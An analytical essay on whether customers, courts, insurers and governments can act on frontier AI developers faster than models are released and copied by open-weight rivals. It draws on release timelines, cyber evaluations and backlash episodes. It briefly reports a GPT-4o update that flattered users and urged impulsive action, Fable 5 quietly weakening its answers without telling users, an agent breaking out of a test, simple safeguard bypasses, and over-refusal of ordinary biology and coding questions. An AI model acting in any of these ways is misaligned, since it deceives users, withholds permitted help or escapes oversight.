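# How fast customers, courts, insurers and governments can constrain frontier AI developers

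## What it means for a constraint to keep pace

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Each company replaces its leading model every few months or faster. Some of the customers, courts, insurers and governments that might restrain these companies act within days, while others take years. A restraint that would have been strong enough when it was first needed can be useless by the time it takes effect, because the developer has moved on to a different model or other people now have the same capability.

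A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached. Legislators have wanted a definition that is easier to check. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, defines a frontier model partly as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That threshold soon became outdated. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification relayed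 in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The statute provides for updates by requiring the California Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations on whom the law should cover, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A definition by capability is vaguer, but it still applies when frontier models take less computing power to train.

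A developer's conduct can lead to a cost, an order or a limit being imposed on it, and each route by which this happens is a channel. There are six to consider. Customers can refuse to buy, switch to a rival or insist on terms. A developer can lose the goodwill of users, staff, investors and politicians through public scandal. Lawsuits can end in damages, a settlement or a court order. Insurers can raise their prices, attach conditions or write an exclusion, a clause that removes cover for a named kind of loss. Export controls let a government decide who abroad may receive chips, computing power or the models themselves. Legislation creates new duties and penalties, and it also gives officials standing powers, meaning legal authority already in force that they can use at once.

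### Four stages of delay

Economists worked out how to take this sort of delay apart long ago. Milton Friedman was writing in 1948 about government attempts to steady the economy, and worried that help would arrive after the recovery had already begun, making the swings worse. In *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Friedman divided the total lag into three: from the need for action to someone's recognition of it, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. For AI developers it helps to cut the last of these in two, since a court order or a lost contract is not yet a change in what the developer does. That gives four stages:

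1. Someone notices the problem.
2. Someone with the power to respond decides to act.
3. The cost or order takes hold: the contract ends, the policy comes up for renewal, the statute reaches its effective date.
4. The developer changes something, for instance by retraining a model, adding a safeguard or postponing a launch.

The sum of the four, L, is the feedback delay. It is the time from the developer's act, or from the harm it causes, to a change in the developer's conduct.

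Friedman drew two conclusions from the division that carry over fairly well. The first is that automatic responses remove the recognition lag. Unemployment payments rise when people lose their jobs, without anyone having to recognize a recession. Similarly, a contract that lets a customer withhold payment whenever a service fails an agreed test spares the customer from having to hold a meeting about it first. The second is that being faster at one stage may mean being slower at another. A central bank can buy bonds the day it decides to, but the purchases work slowly through interest rates, while public spending takes a long time to arrange and then employs people almost immediately. Friedman called these indications "none too trustworthy", and the parallel with AI is looser still. Even so, a customer can cancel a subscription in an afternoon without anyone at the developer noticing, while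 a statute that took years to pass can bind every developer on the day it takes effect, so measuring only the time to a decision would make customers look like a faster constraint than they are.

### Two clocks to compare it with

L, the time a channel takes to act, can be compared with the release interval, R, the time between one developer's successive major models. Six months is quick for a court, but a company that ships a new model every four months will have released another by then. L divided by R gives the number of further releases the developer makes before the channel acts. If L is below R, the channel can shape the next release.

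The other comparison is with how long the capability takes to spread to everybody else. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service, where the developer can monitor use or withdraw access. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify, so nobody can recall it. The diffusion lag, D, is the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model of similar capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that misuse becomes harder to prevent and trace once people can copy and alter a model outside controlled settings. If L is below D, the channel can act before a comparable open-weight model is released.

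Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer releases a closed model on January 1, and that the model has a flaw which makes it useful to criminals. The developer releases a new model every four months (R = 4), and an open-weight model catches up after nine (D = 9). Three constraints respond, with all times in months:

| Constraint | Noticing | Deciding | Taking hold | Changing | L | L/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
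| A large customer threatens to leave | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| An agency uses a standing power | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| A legislature passes a new statute | 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 5.5 |

The customer gets a change on April 1, a month before the next model comes out. The agency gets one on July 1, after the May model is out, perhaps with the same flaw, but three months before the open-weight equivalent. The statute changes the developer's conduct on November 1 of the following year. By then the developer has released five newer models, and the original capability has been available to download for thirteen months. Even without the twelve months spent deciding, the statute would take ten months, which is longer than both R and D.

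The agency's 1.5 is an average over all possible starting points. With a four-month release cycle, a six-month delay spans one later release if it begins on a release day and two if it begins three months into the cycle. The starting point also matters for the tests, which make a fair comparison only when L is measured from the release. If a flaw first causes harm three months after launch, any channel has one month left to affect the next model.

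A constraint that passes a test may have only a limited effect. One that arrives a month before launch can lead the developer to postpone the launch or add a filter, but it comes too late to change how the developer trained the model. Withdrawing a model before D has run out does not stop other companies from working toward the same capability. A constraint that fails the second test can still help when the harm comes through the developer's own service. For example, a company that mishandles its users' conversations can still stop after open-weight models have caught up.

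Lengthening the release interval, R, also lowers the ratio L/R. In *Leverage Points*, Donella Meadows, who studied how complex systems respond to intervention, argues that delays are often hard to shorten and that slowing the system down offers more leverage. In the example, lengthening the release interval from four months to eight would let the agency's order arrive before the next model, even if the agency worked no faster.

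### The pacing problem and the dilemma of control

The legal scholar Gary Marchant calls it the pacing problem when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, ASU News, 2018). The problem is older than AI. When a US appeals court ruled in 2001 on how Microsoft had treated its competitors about six years earlier, the judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

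The mismatch is wider with AI. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Voluntary standards can be just as slow. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complained that the international standard for managing AI risk took four to five years to develop, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A developer releasing a model every four months would release twelve to fifteen in that time.

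*The Moral Check* (2026), a recent paper on AI governance, traces the pacing problem to both Marchant and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Collingridge's 1980 argument differs from Marchant's and is in some ways more troubling, because faster institutions would not fully solve the problem he describes. In the central passage, quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he argues that early on, when people can still control a technology, they cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In terms of the four stages, an early attempt stalls at noticing, while a late one gets past noticing easily but is slow at every later stage, because businesses and users have by then come to rely on the technology and will resist. A channel's L can therefore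 grow as adoption grows.

Bengio and colleagues describe today's version as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait leave society exposed. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts over several rounds about European AI policy. One participant pointed out that the EU's AI Act took multiple years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early. The experts reached no strong consensus on whether the Act's approach of sorting AI uses by risk would hold up as general-purpose models improved.

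*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma was usually not binding in practice, because control lagged at first but then caught up. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards, which they could do because the pollutants were familiar even when the engines were new. Aviation and nuclear power did well because a limited number of competent operators could build precaution into equipment, procedures and training.

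The article limits the first kind of success to cases where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible, and it counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases. General-purpose AI fits that description well. It is reasonable to hope that a constraint will catch up with a flaw that a developer can fix in its next closed model. Once the weights are public, catching up may no longer be possible, so D deserves a separate test. Collingridge's remedies, as listed by Genus and Stirling, include keeping options open and enhancing controllability. An open-weight release works against both, because the developer can no longer switch the model off.

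### Changes made in advance

A channel with a long L can still keep pace, because developers may respond before it takes effect. An anticipation effect is a change a developer makes because it expects a cost or rule that has not yet arrived. In the invented example, a developer that reads the bill in May and thinks it will pass might alter its September model, fourteen months before the statute would have forced any change.

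Central banks rely on borrowers and lenders adjusting before a policy changes. Financial markets once had to work out for themselves what the US Federal Reserve was doing. Now "we start telling people in advance," according to Christopher Waller, one of its governors, quoted in Marketplace's *Milton Friedman’s long and variable lag explained* (2023). In 1948, Friedman wrote that if businesses were confident the government would reach its goal, they would have reason to behave in ways that made the task much easier. But he declined to count on that confidence, because it would appear only if the scheme worked reasonably well without it. He thought people should judge a proposal mainly by its direct effects. The same caution applies to AI, because developers have little reason to act early if they expect a bill to die in committee or a penalty to go uncollected.

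Developers also have little to anticipate when the cost would fall on someone else. Noam Kolt argues in the Washington University Law Review that organizations building AI systems do not bear the costs of diffuse harms to society and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards. Anticipating a cost can lead a developer to act before it arrives, but only if some channel can impose that cost on the developer.

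### What dates can and cannot establish

A sequence of dates can show that a change followed some pressure, but the developer may have planned the change anyway. Short release intervals make this attribution problem worse. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a scandal at a random time will come two months before the next release on average. Any improvement in that release will then look like a two-month response, even if the scandal had nothing to do with it. The records needed to settle the question are usually inside the company. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed.

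Outsiders still have some evidence that pressure caused a change if the developer had publicly committed to the opposite course the week before, if the change matches a specific demand, or if rivals who faced no such pressure left their own products alone. The company's own explanation is weaker evidence, since it may prefer to present a forced change as voluntary, or a planned change as a response to its critics. A developer may also change course before a rule takes effect, in which case an observer who compares conduct just before and just after the effective date will wrongly conclude that the rule did nothing.

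A fast change is also not necessarily a useful one. A developer can reword a policy page within hours of a bad headline without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, so customers may well be pushing for an earlier launch. If the developer responds by cutting a month of testing, the customers' channel has passed both timing tests and made the model less safe.

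## How often new models appear and how soon others match them

OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new best model about every two months, and the leading open-weight models have recently taken roughly four to seven months to match closed ones. These intervals are rough values for R and D, and a constraint has to act faster than both. Both values vary a good deal depending on what is counted.

### The release interval

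Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists major releases since early 2025, defined as models that scored higher on the index than anything the same company had released before. It omits OpenAI's mini models and Google's Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper. The release dates come from Epoch, with the date for Gemini 4 Argon taken from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

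| OpenAI | Days since last | Anthropic | Days since last | Google | Days since last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (Apr 16, 2025) | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24, 2025) | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version (Jun 17, 2025) | – |
| GPT-5 (Aug 7, 2025) | 113 | Claude Opus 4 (May 22, 2025) | 87 | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18, 2025) | 154 |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 11, 2025) | 126 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Aug 5, 2025) | 75 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19, 2026) | 93 |
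| GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 5, 2026) | 56 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29, 2025) | 55 | Gemini 4 Argon (Oct 13, 2026) | 236 |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 5, 2026) | 28 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 24, 2025) | 56 | | |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 23, 2026) | 49 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 5, 2026) | 73 | | |
| | | Claude Opus 4.7 (Apr 16, 2026) | 70 | | |
| Median | 56 | | 71.5 | | 154 |

Google's median is based on only three intervals, so adding or removing one model would change it a lot. The other two medians are somewhat less sensitive. The OpenAI intervals that end in 2026 are 56, 28 and 49 days, and the Anthropic ones are 73 and 70. Their medians, 49 and 71.5 days, match the figures that the investment firm ARK gives for 2026 to date. ARK probably counted the same releases up to about the end of April. If so, its Anthropic figure is the midpoint of just two intervals.

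The pace seems to have held since then. OpenAI followed GPT-5.5 with at least three more numbered models by October 23 (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol), or at least one every two months. Anthropic followed Opus 4.7 with at least five models by November 11 (Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), or one every six weeks. Some of the five may not have been Anthropic's best model when they came out, but Fable 5.2 was. It scored 174 on Epoch's index, a record for any company, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

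Counting minor versions shortens the interval. The table omits GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, because it scored 0.3 points below GPT-5, a difference far smaller than the error in either score. Including it lowers OpenAI's median from 56 days to 52.5. Including two of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lowers Anthropic's median from 71.5 days to 56.5. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts point releases throughout and reports average gaps of 35 days for OpenAI and 29 for Anthropic in 2026 up to July 16, compared with 103 and 116 days in 2024. It also reports a new model every eight days across seven companies combined, but attributes most of that pace to more companies releasing models. The combined figure is of little use here because a constraint on one developer has to keep up with that developer's own releases.

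Segreto suspects that part of the speed-up is a one-time effect of companies releasing improvements as they are ready instead of saving them for an annual flagship. Large gains are much rarer than releases. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) found that the major labs together release about twenty models a month, but that frontier gains of three points or more on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis came only about every 3.5 months. Whole-number generations take longer still. Google took 329 days to get from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon.

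The right count depends on what a constraint requires the developer to change. A developer can release a new filter with a point release or between releases. A change to the base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, may have to wait through several releases because developers reuse base models. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, states on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. For most purposes, about two months seems a fair middle value for R, and it is close to the table's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic.

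### How much changes between releases

The two-month interval matters more because models are improving quickly. The evaluation group METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

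If that rate held, a constraint that took six months to act would apply to models with a horizon about three times as long as when the trouble began. For a constraint that took 22 months, the horizon would be about seventy times as long. Rules based on what models could do at the start would by then describe systems much weaker than the current ones.

The trend is steeper than earlier estimates suggested. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gives the newer estimate, also puts the doubling time in METR's earlier software results at 4.2 months. These figures use a stricter standard, based on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, so they are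 not directly comparable with METR's 3.6 months.

Test tasks are tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with task lengths that OpenAI and Google have reported from inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. This criticism applies mostly to forecasts about research and office work. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where some of the work (finding a flaw, writing a program to exploit it) is much like the test tasks.

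Models can also become more capable without a release. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. The newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A constraint triggered only by new model names would not have applied to it.

### The diffusion lag

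To estimate D, evaluators test an open-weight model, look for the closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two. They differ in which tests they use, which models they compare and when they stop counting.

The shortest estimates concern general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 finding that the lag averaged about three months. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores have wide error bars. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on April 20, 2026 with a score of 151.6 and a range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Averaging over several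 models reduces the uncertainty, but a change from three months to four is too small to call a trend.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covered only cybersecurity and compared models in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and breaking into web applications. Someone with general technical knowledge could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten or more years' experience in security. Each model got five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February, so it was four months behind.

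The second comparison used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about twenty machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. Together, the two comparisons gave an overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given a lag of 6 to 10 months.

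AISI treats the range result as the weaker of the two because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. The ranges have no human defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, the record of its steps doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

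The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solve which tasks. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, as AISI also found on its short tasks. In overall capability, it matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

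The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It reports that on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

| Evaluator | Date | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | General capability | Average of several | 3 months |
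| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | Average of several | 4 months |
| CAISI | Jul 2026 | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Jul 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Jul 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Jul 2026 | Cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Oct 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

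Estimates of the lag differ partly because they cover different capabilities. Using one method throughout, CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. No single value of D covers capabilities as different as hacking and biology, so judging a constraint aimed at one danger requires the lag for that danger.

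Public tests also tend to overstate the ability of a model that has seen similar questions in training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, which would put it two months behind at most. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) likewise said GLM-5.2's abilities rivaled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, while Mythos Preview scored 80%. The two were much closer on a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, at 75% and 90%, and both score close to 100% on competition mathematics for high school students.

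Most of the apparent conflict between the cyber estimates probably comes from measuring the lag to different end dates. An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released and grows until the next good open model arrives. AISI counted from one release to another. Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months, as Mantell and Stewart describe it, is measured back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some weeks. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released March 5) and GPT-5.5 (162, released April 23), and Z.ai had planned to publish its weights around August 28. The lag between releases was therefore between four and six months, which fits AISI's range.

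A developer releases a new model about every two months (R), and open-weight models match it four to seven months after release (D). If an agency needs six months to change a developer's conduct, the developer will release about three more models in that time. The agency has a roughly even chance of succeeding before an open-weight equivalent appears.

### The jump in Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave access only to selected organizations that defend important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), calls it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) from start to finish without help. The UK tests support the idea of a jump, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which followed within weeks,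 both scored well above the trend that AISI had fitted to earlier models. Mythos Preview completed every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, so the suite could no longer measure it properly. Its newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts.

AISI warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict how soon open models will match the latest jump. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump. The lag will stay the same only if the followers make this jump as quickly as the leaders did. They could take much longer if it needed a new technique, or computing power that US chip limits keep from Chinese companies, but no longer than usual if it came from training methods that are easy to copy.

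Evidence from July favored a long wait before others match the best closed models at hacking, even though the gap in general use seemed to be narrowing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked so strong in general use that the newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate of the overall gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. However, Kimi K3 did finish "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts.

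Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai reports that the model's cyber ability grew faster than expected and that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests. Since the base model had not changed, much of the improvement must have come from further training, which is easier to copy than a new base model.

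GLM-5.3 has not matched Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart list it at 160 against 165, and more than six months after the April announcement no open-weight model had scored higher. They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. But an attacker only needs a model that can do the job, even if it scores slightly lower. By that standard, Fasano and colleagues concluded on September 29 that comparable models "have now arrived". Anthropic, which sells closed models, has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, has argued for months that people exaggerate the danger of open models, yet agrees that GLM-5.3 crosses the threshold. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by studying security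 fixes that had not yet reached users.

If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, D for this capability was a little under five months. That is close to the short end of the ordinary range, so the jump added hardly any time before others caught up. Harm from a capability doesn't necessarily come as soon as it spreads, though. Lambert saw little public evidence of change in the first month or so after the weights came out, but became more nervous in late October after a burst of severe software flaws and a large theft from a cryptocurrency exchange.

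### Use before release

Both measures count from a model's release, but its developer has the model earlier. OpenAI presented o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025, almost four months later, according to Epoch AI's dates. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before the public. Before release, a company's staff can already use a model, including to help develop its successor.

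How much this matters is hard to judge from outside. METR got unusual access to Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up research there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster.

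If staff use a model for two months before launch, a customer response that takes three months from launch arrives five months after staff first used the model. When harm happens inside the company, such as an agent breaking out of a test, customers may have no product to cancel and no way of knowing about the harm. An inspector with a right to examine unreleased models can act before launch as well as after it, and so has two extra months before an open-weight equivalent appears.

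### Weights that nobody can recall

AISI points out that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose control over access, so they can no longer block requests or ban users. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after release, but someone with the weights can often undo it cheaply. Z.ai built several protections into GLM-5.3, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such measures become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

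The same permanence is part of what users like about open weights. Nobody can raise the price, change the model's behavior or switch it off, and AISI counts this among the real benefits. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer software projects need strong tools as much as the large companies that Anthropic selected. That may well be right, but an official who later learns that a particular release was a mistake still can't recall it.

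That leaves customers, courts, insurers and governments a short period to respond to a finished open-weight model, between its announcement and the publication of its weights. Z.ai set this period at two weeks for GLM-5.3. Moonshot planned eleven days for Kimi K3, from July 16 to July 27, and later released the weights, TechInformed reported. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before the planned release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after the weights did, too late to stop the release.

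## Pressure from customers

Pressure from customers usually reaches a developer first, because the developer already monitors how they use its product. When OpenAI updates ChatGPT, its staff can see within hours whether people are pressing the thumbs-down button or using the service less, and cancelled subscriptions follow soon after. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, a developer responded one to three days after a release that upset its users, much less than the two-month interval between releases. But all three cases involved changes that a developer can easily undo, and in other disputes customers have pushed for fewer safeguards.

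### From complaint to lost revenue

How soon a developer loses revenue from an unhappy customer depends on how the customer pays. Some companies pay per request through an API, an interface that lets their software use a model, and can switch to a rival the same day. A ChatGPT subscriber pays by the month, so someone who becomes unhappy at a random time has about two weeks left, on average, before the next payment. The average wait is six months under an annual contract, or about three more releases, and a year under a two-year contract, or about six more. Buyers can complain or cut back earlier, but the developer may not lose the revenue until renewal.

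Government purchases are slower still. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A defense agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could support classified projects. A new supplier facing the same process would release about nine models before the vetting ended.

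Slow procurement has the advantage of letting the buyer check a model before using it. Each time Anthropic offers the department a new version of Claude, the department and outside cloud companies test it before approving it for operations. A flaw found during testing never reaches the department's users. Other customers may already have the model, though, so the testing delays the department's adoption but not the release.

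### Three quick reversals

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came three days after the release began, and the full withdrawal was complete after about five.

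User feedback had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before launch, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted the users and launched. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let personality problems block a release. If it kept that promise, the episode also changed how OpenAI prepares later models, but outsiders can confirm the rollback much more easily than the new procedure.

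The second reversal concerned the same model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The next day it decided to let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI Brings Back GPT-4o for Paid Users*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then announced a wider return, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates to August 12. GPT-4o became a default option for every paying user, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

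Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the return of GPT-4o to lost subscribers. Altman, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, said OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued things about the model. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some users had been using their favorite models as therapists or friends. OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as a safety concern only three months earlier. The restored model was not the flattering April version, but customers were arguably still pushing OpenAI in the wrong direction on safety.

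Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Its system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, revealed that the model would give weaker help with some requests about building advanced AI without telling users. On Wednesday the company apologized and said it would make this safeguard visible, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The restriction stayed, but from that week users would see each flagged request pass to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for the refusal.

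| Event | Release | First response | Days | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Apr 24, 2025 | Apr 27 | 3 | New standing instructions, then a return to the previous version by about day 5 |
| Removal of GPT-4o | Aug 7, 2025 | Aug 8 | 1 | The old model returned for Plus subscribers, then for all paying users on day 5 |
| Hidden safeguards in Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | Jun 10 (announced) | 1 | Users see when a safeguard applies and which model answers |

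The pressure very probably caused these changes. Each developer had committed to the opposite course only days earlier, and in the last two cases the developer gave critics something specific they had asked for. The Fable 5 reversal is harder to attribute to customers alone, since many of the critics were AI researchers complaining in public, and Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares earlier that month.

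None of the fixes required OpenAI or Anthropic to retrain a model before users saw a difference. A developer can withdraw an update in a day if it has kept an earlier version without the flaw. If the flaw goes back several versions, or comes from the base model, the developer has no suitable version to restore.

Customers also have to notice the problem. Anyone could see that GPT-4o was gushing or that it had disappeared from the menu. Users learned about Fable 5's hidden safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the system card. A developer that disclosed less might have avoided the complaints, so such a backlash can encourage companies to publish less.

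In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses. A hidden one can be narrower and flag fewer innocent requests. Anthropic had chosen the hidden kind to ship quickly. The reversal may therefore have made the safeguard easier to get around, but that seems acceptable, because people can't allow for worse answers if they don't know they are getting them. Willison wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely.

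### What customers ask for

Users continued to complain about refusals when Fable 5, which a government order had taken off the market, returned on July 1 with safeguards Anthropic had added against cyberattacks. Within days, they objected that the model was refusing basic biology questions and restricting ordinary coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic said it would work in the coming weeks to separate misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. Subscribers also complained about planned usage limits, and the company extended their full access through July 12.

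Many such complaints are justified. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Those refusals seem to have protected no one. But customers notice every legitimate request that a filter blocks and almost none of the attacks it stops, so a developer that listened only to them would keep loosening its filters until something went wrong.

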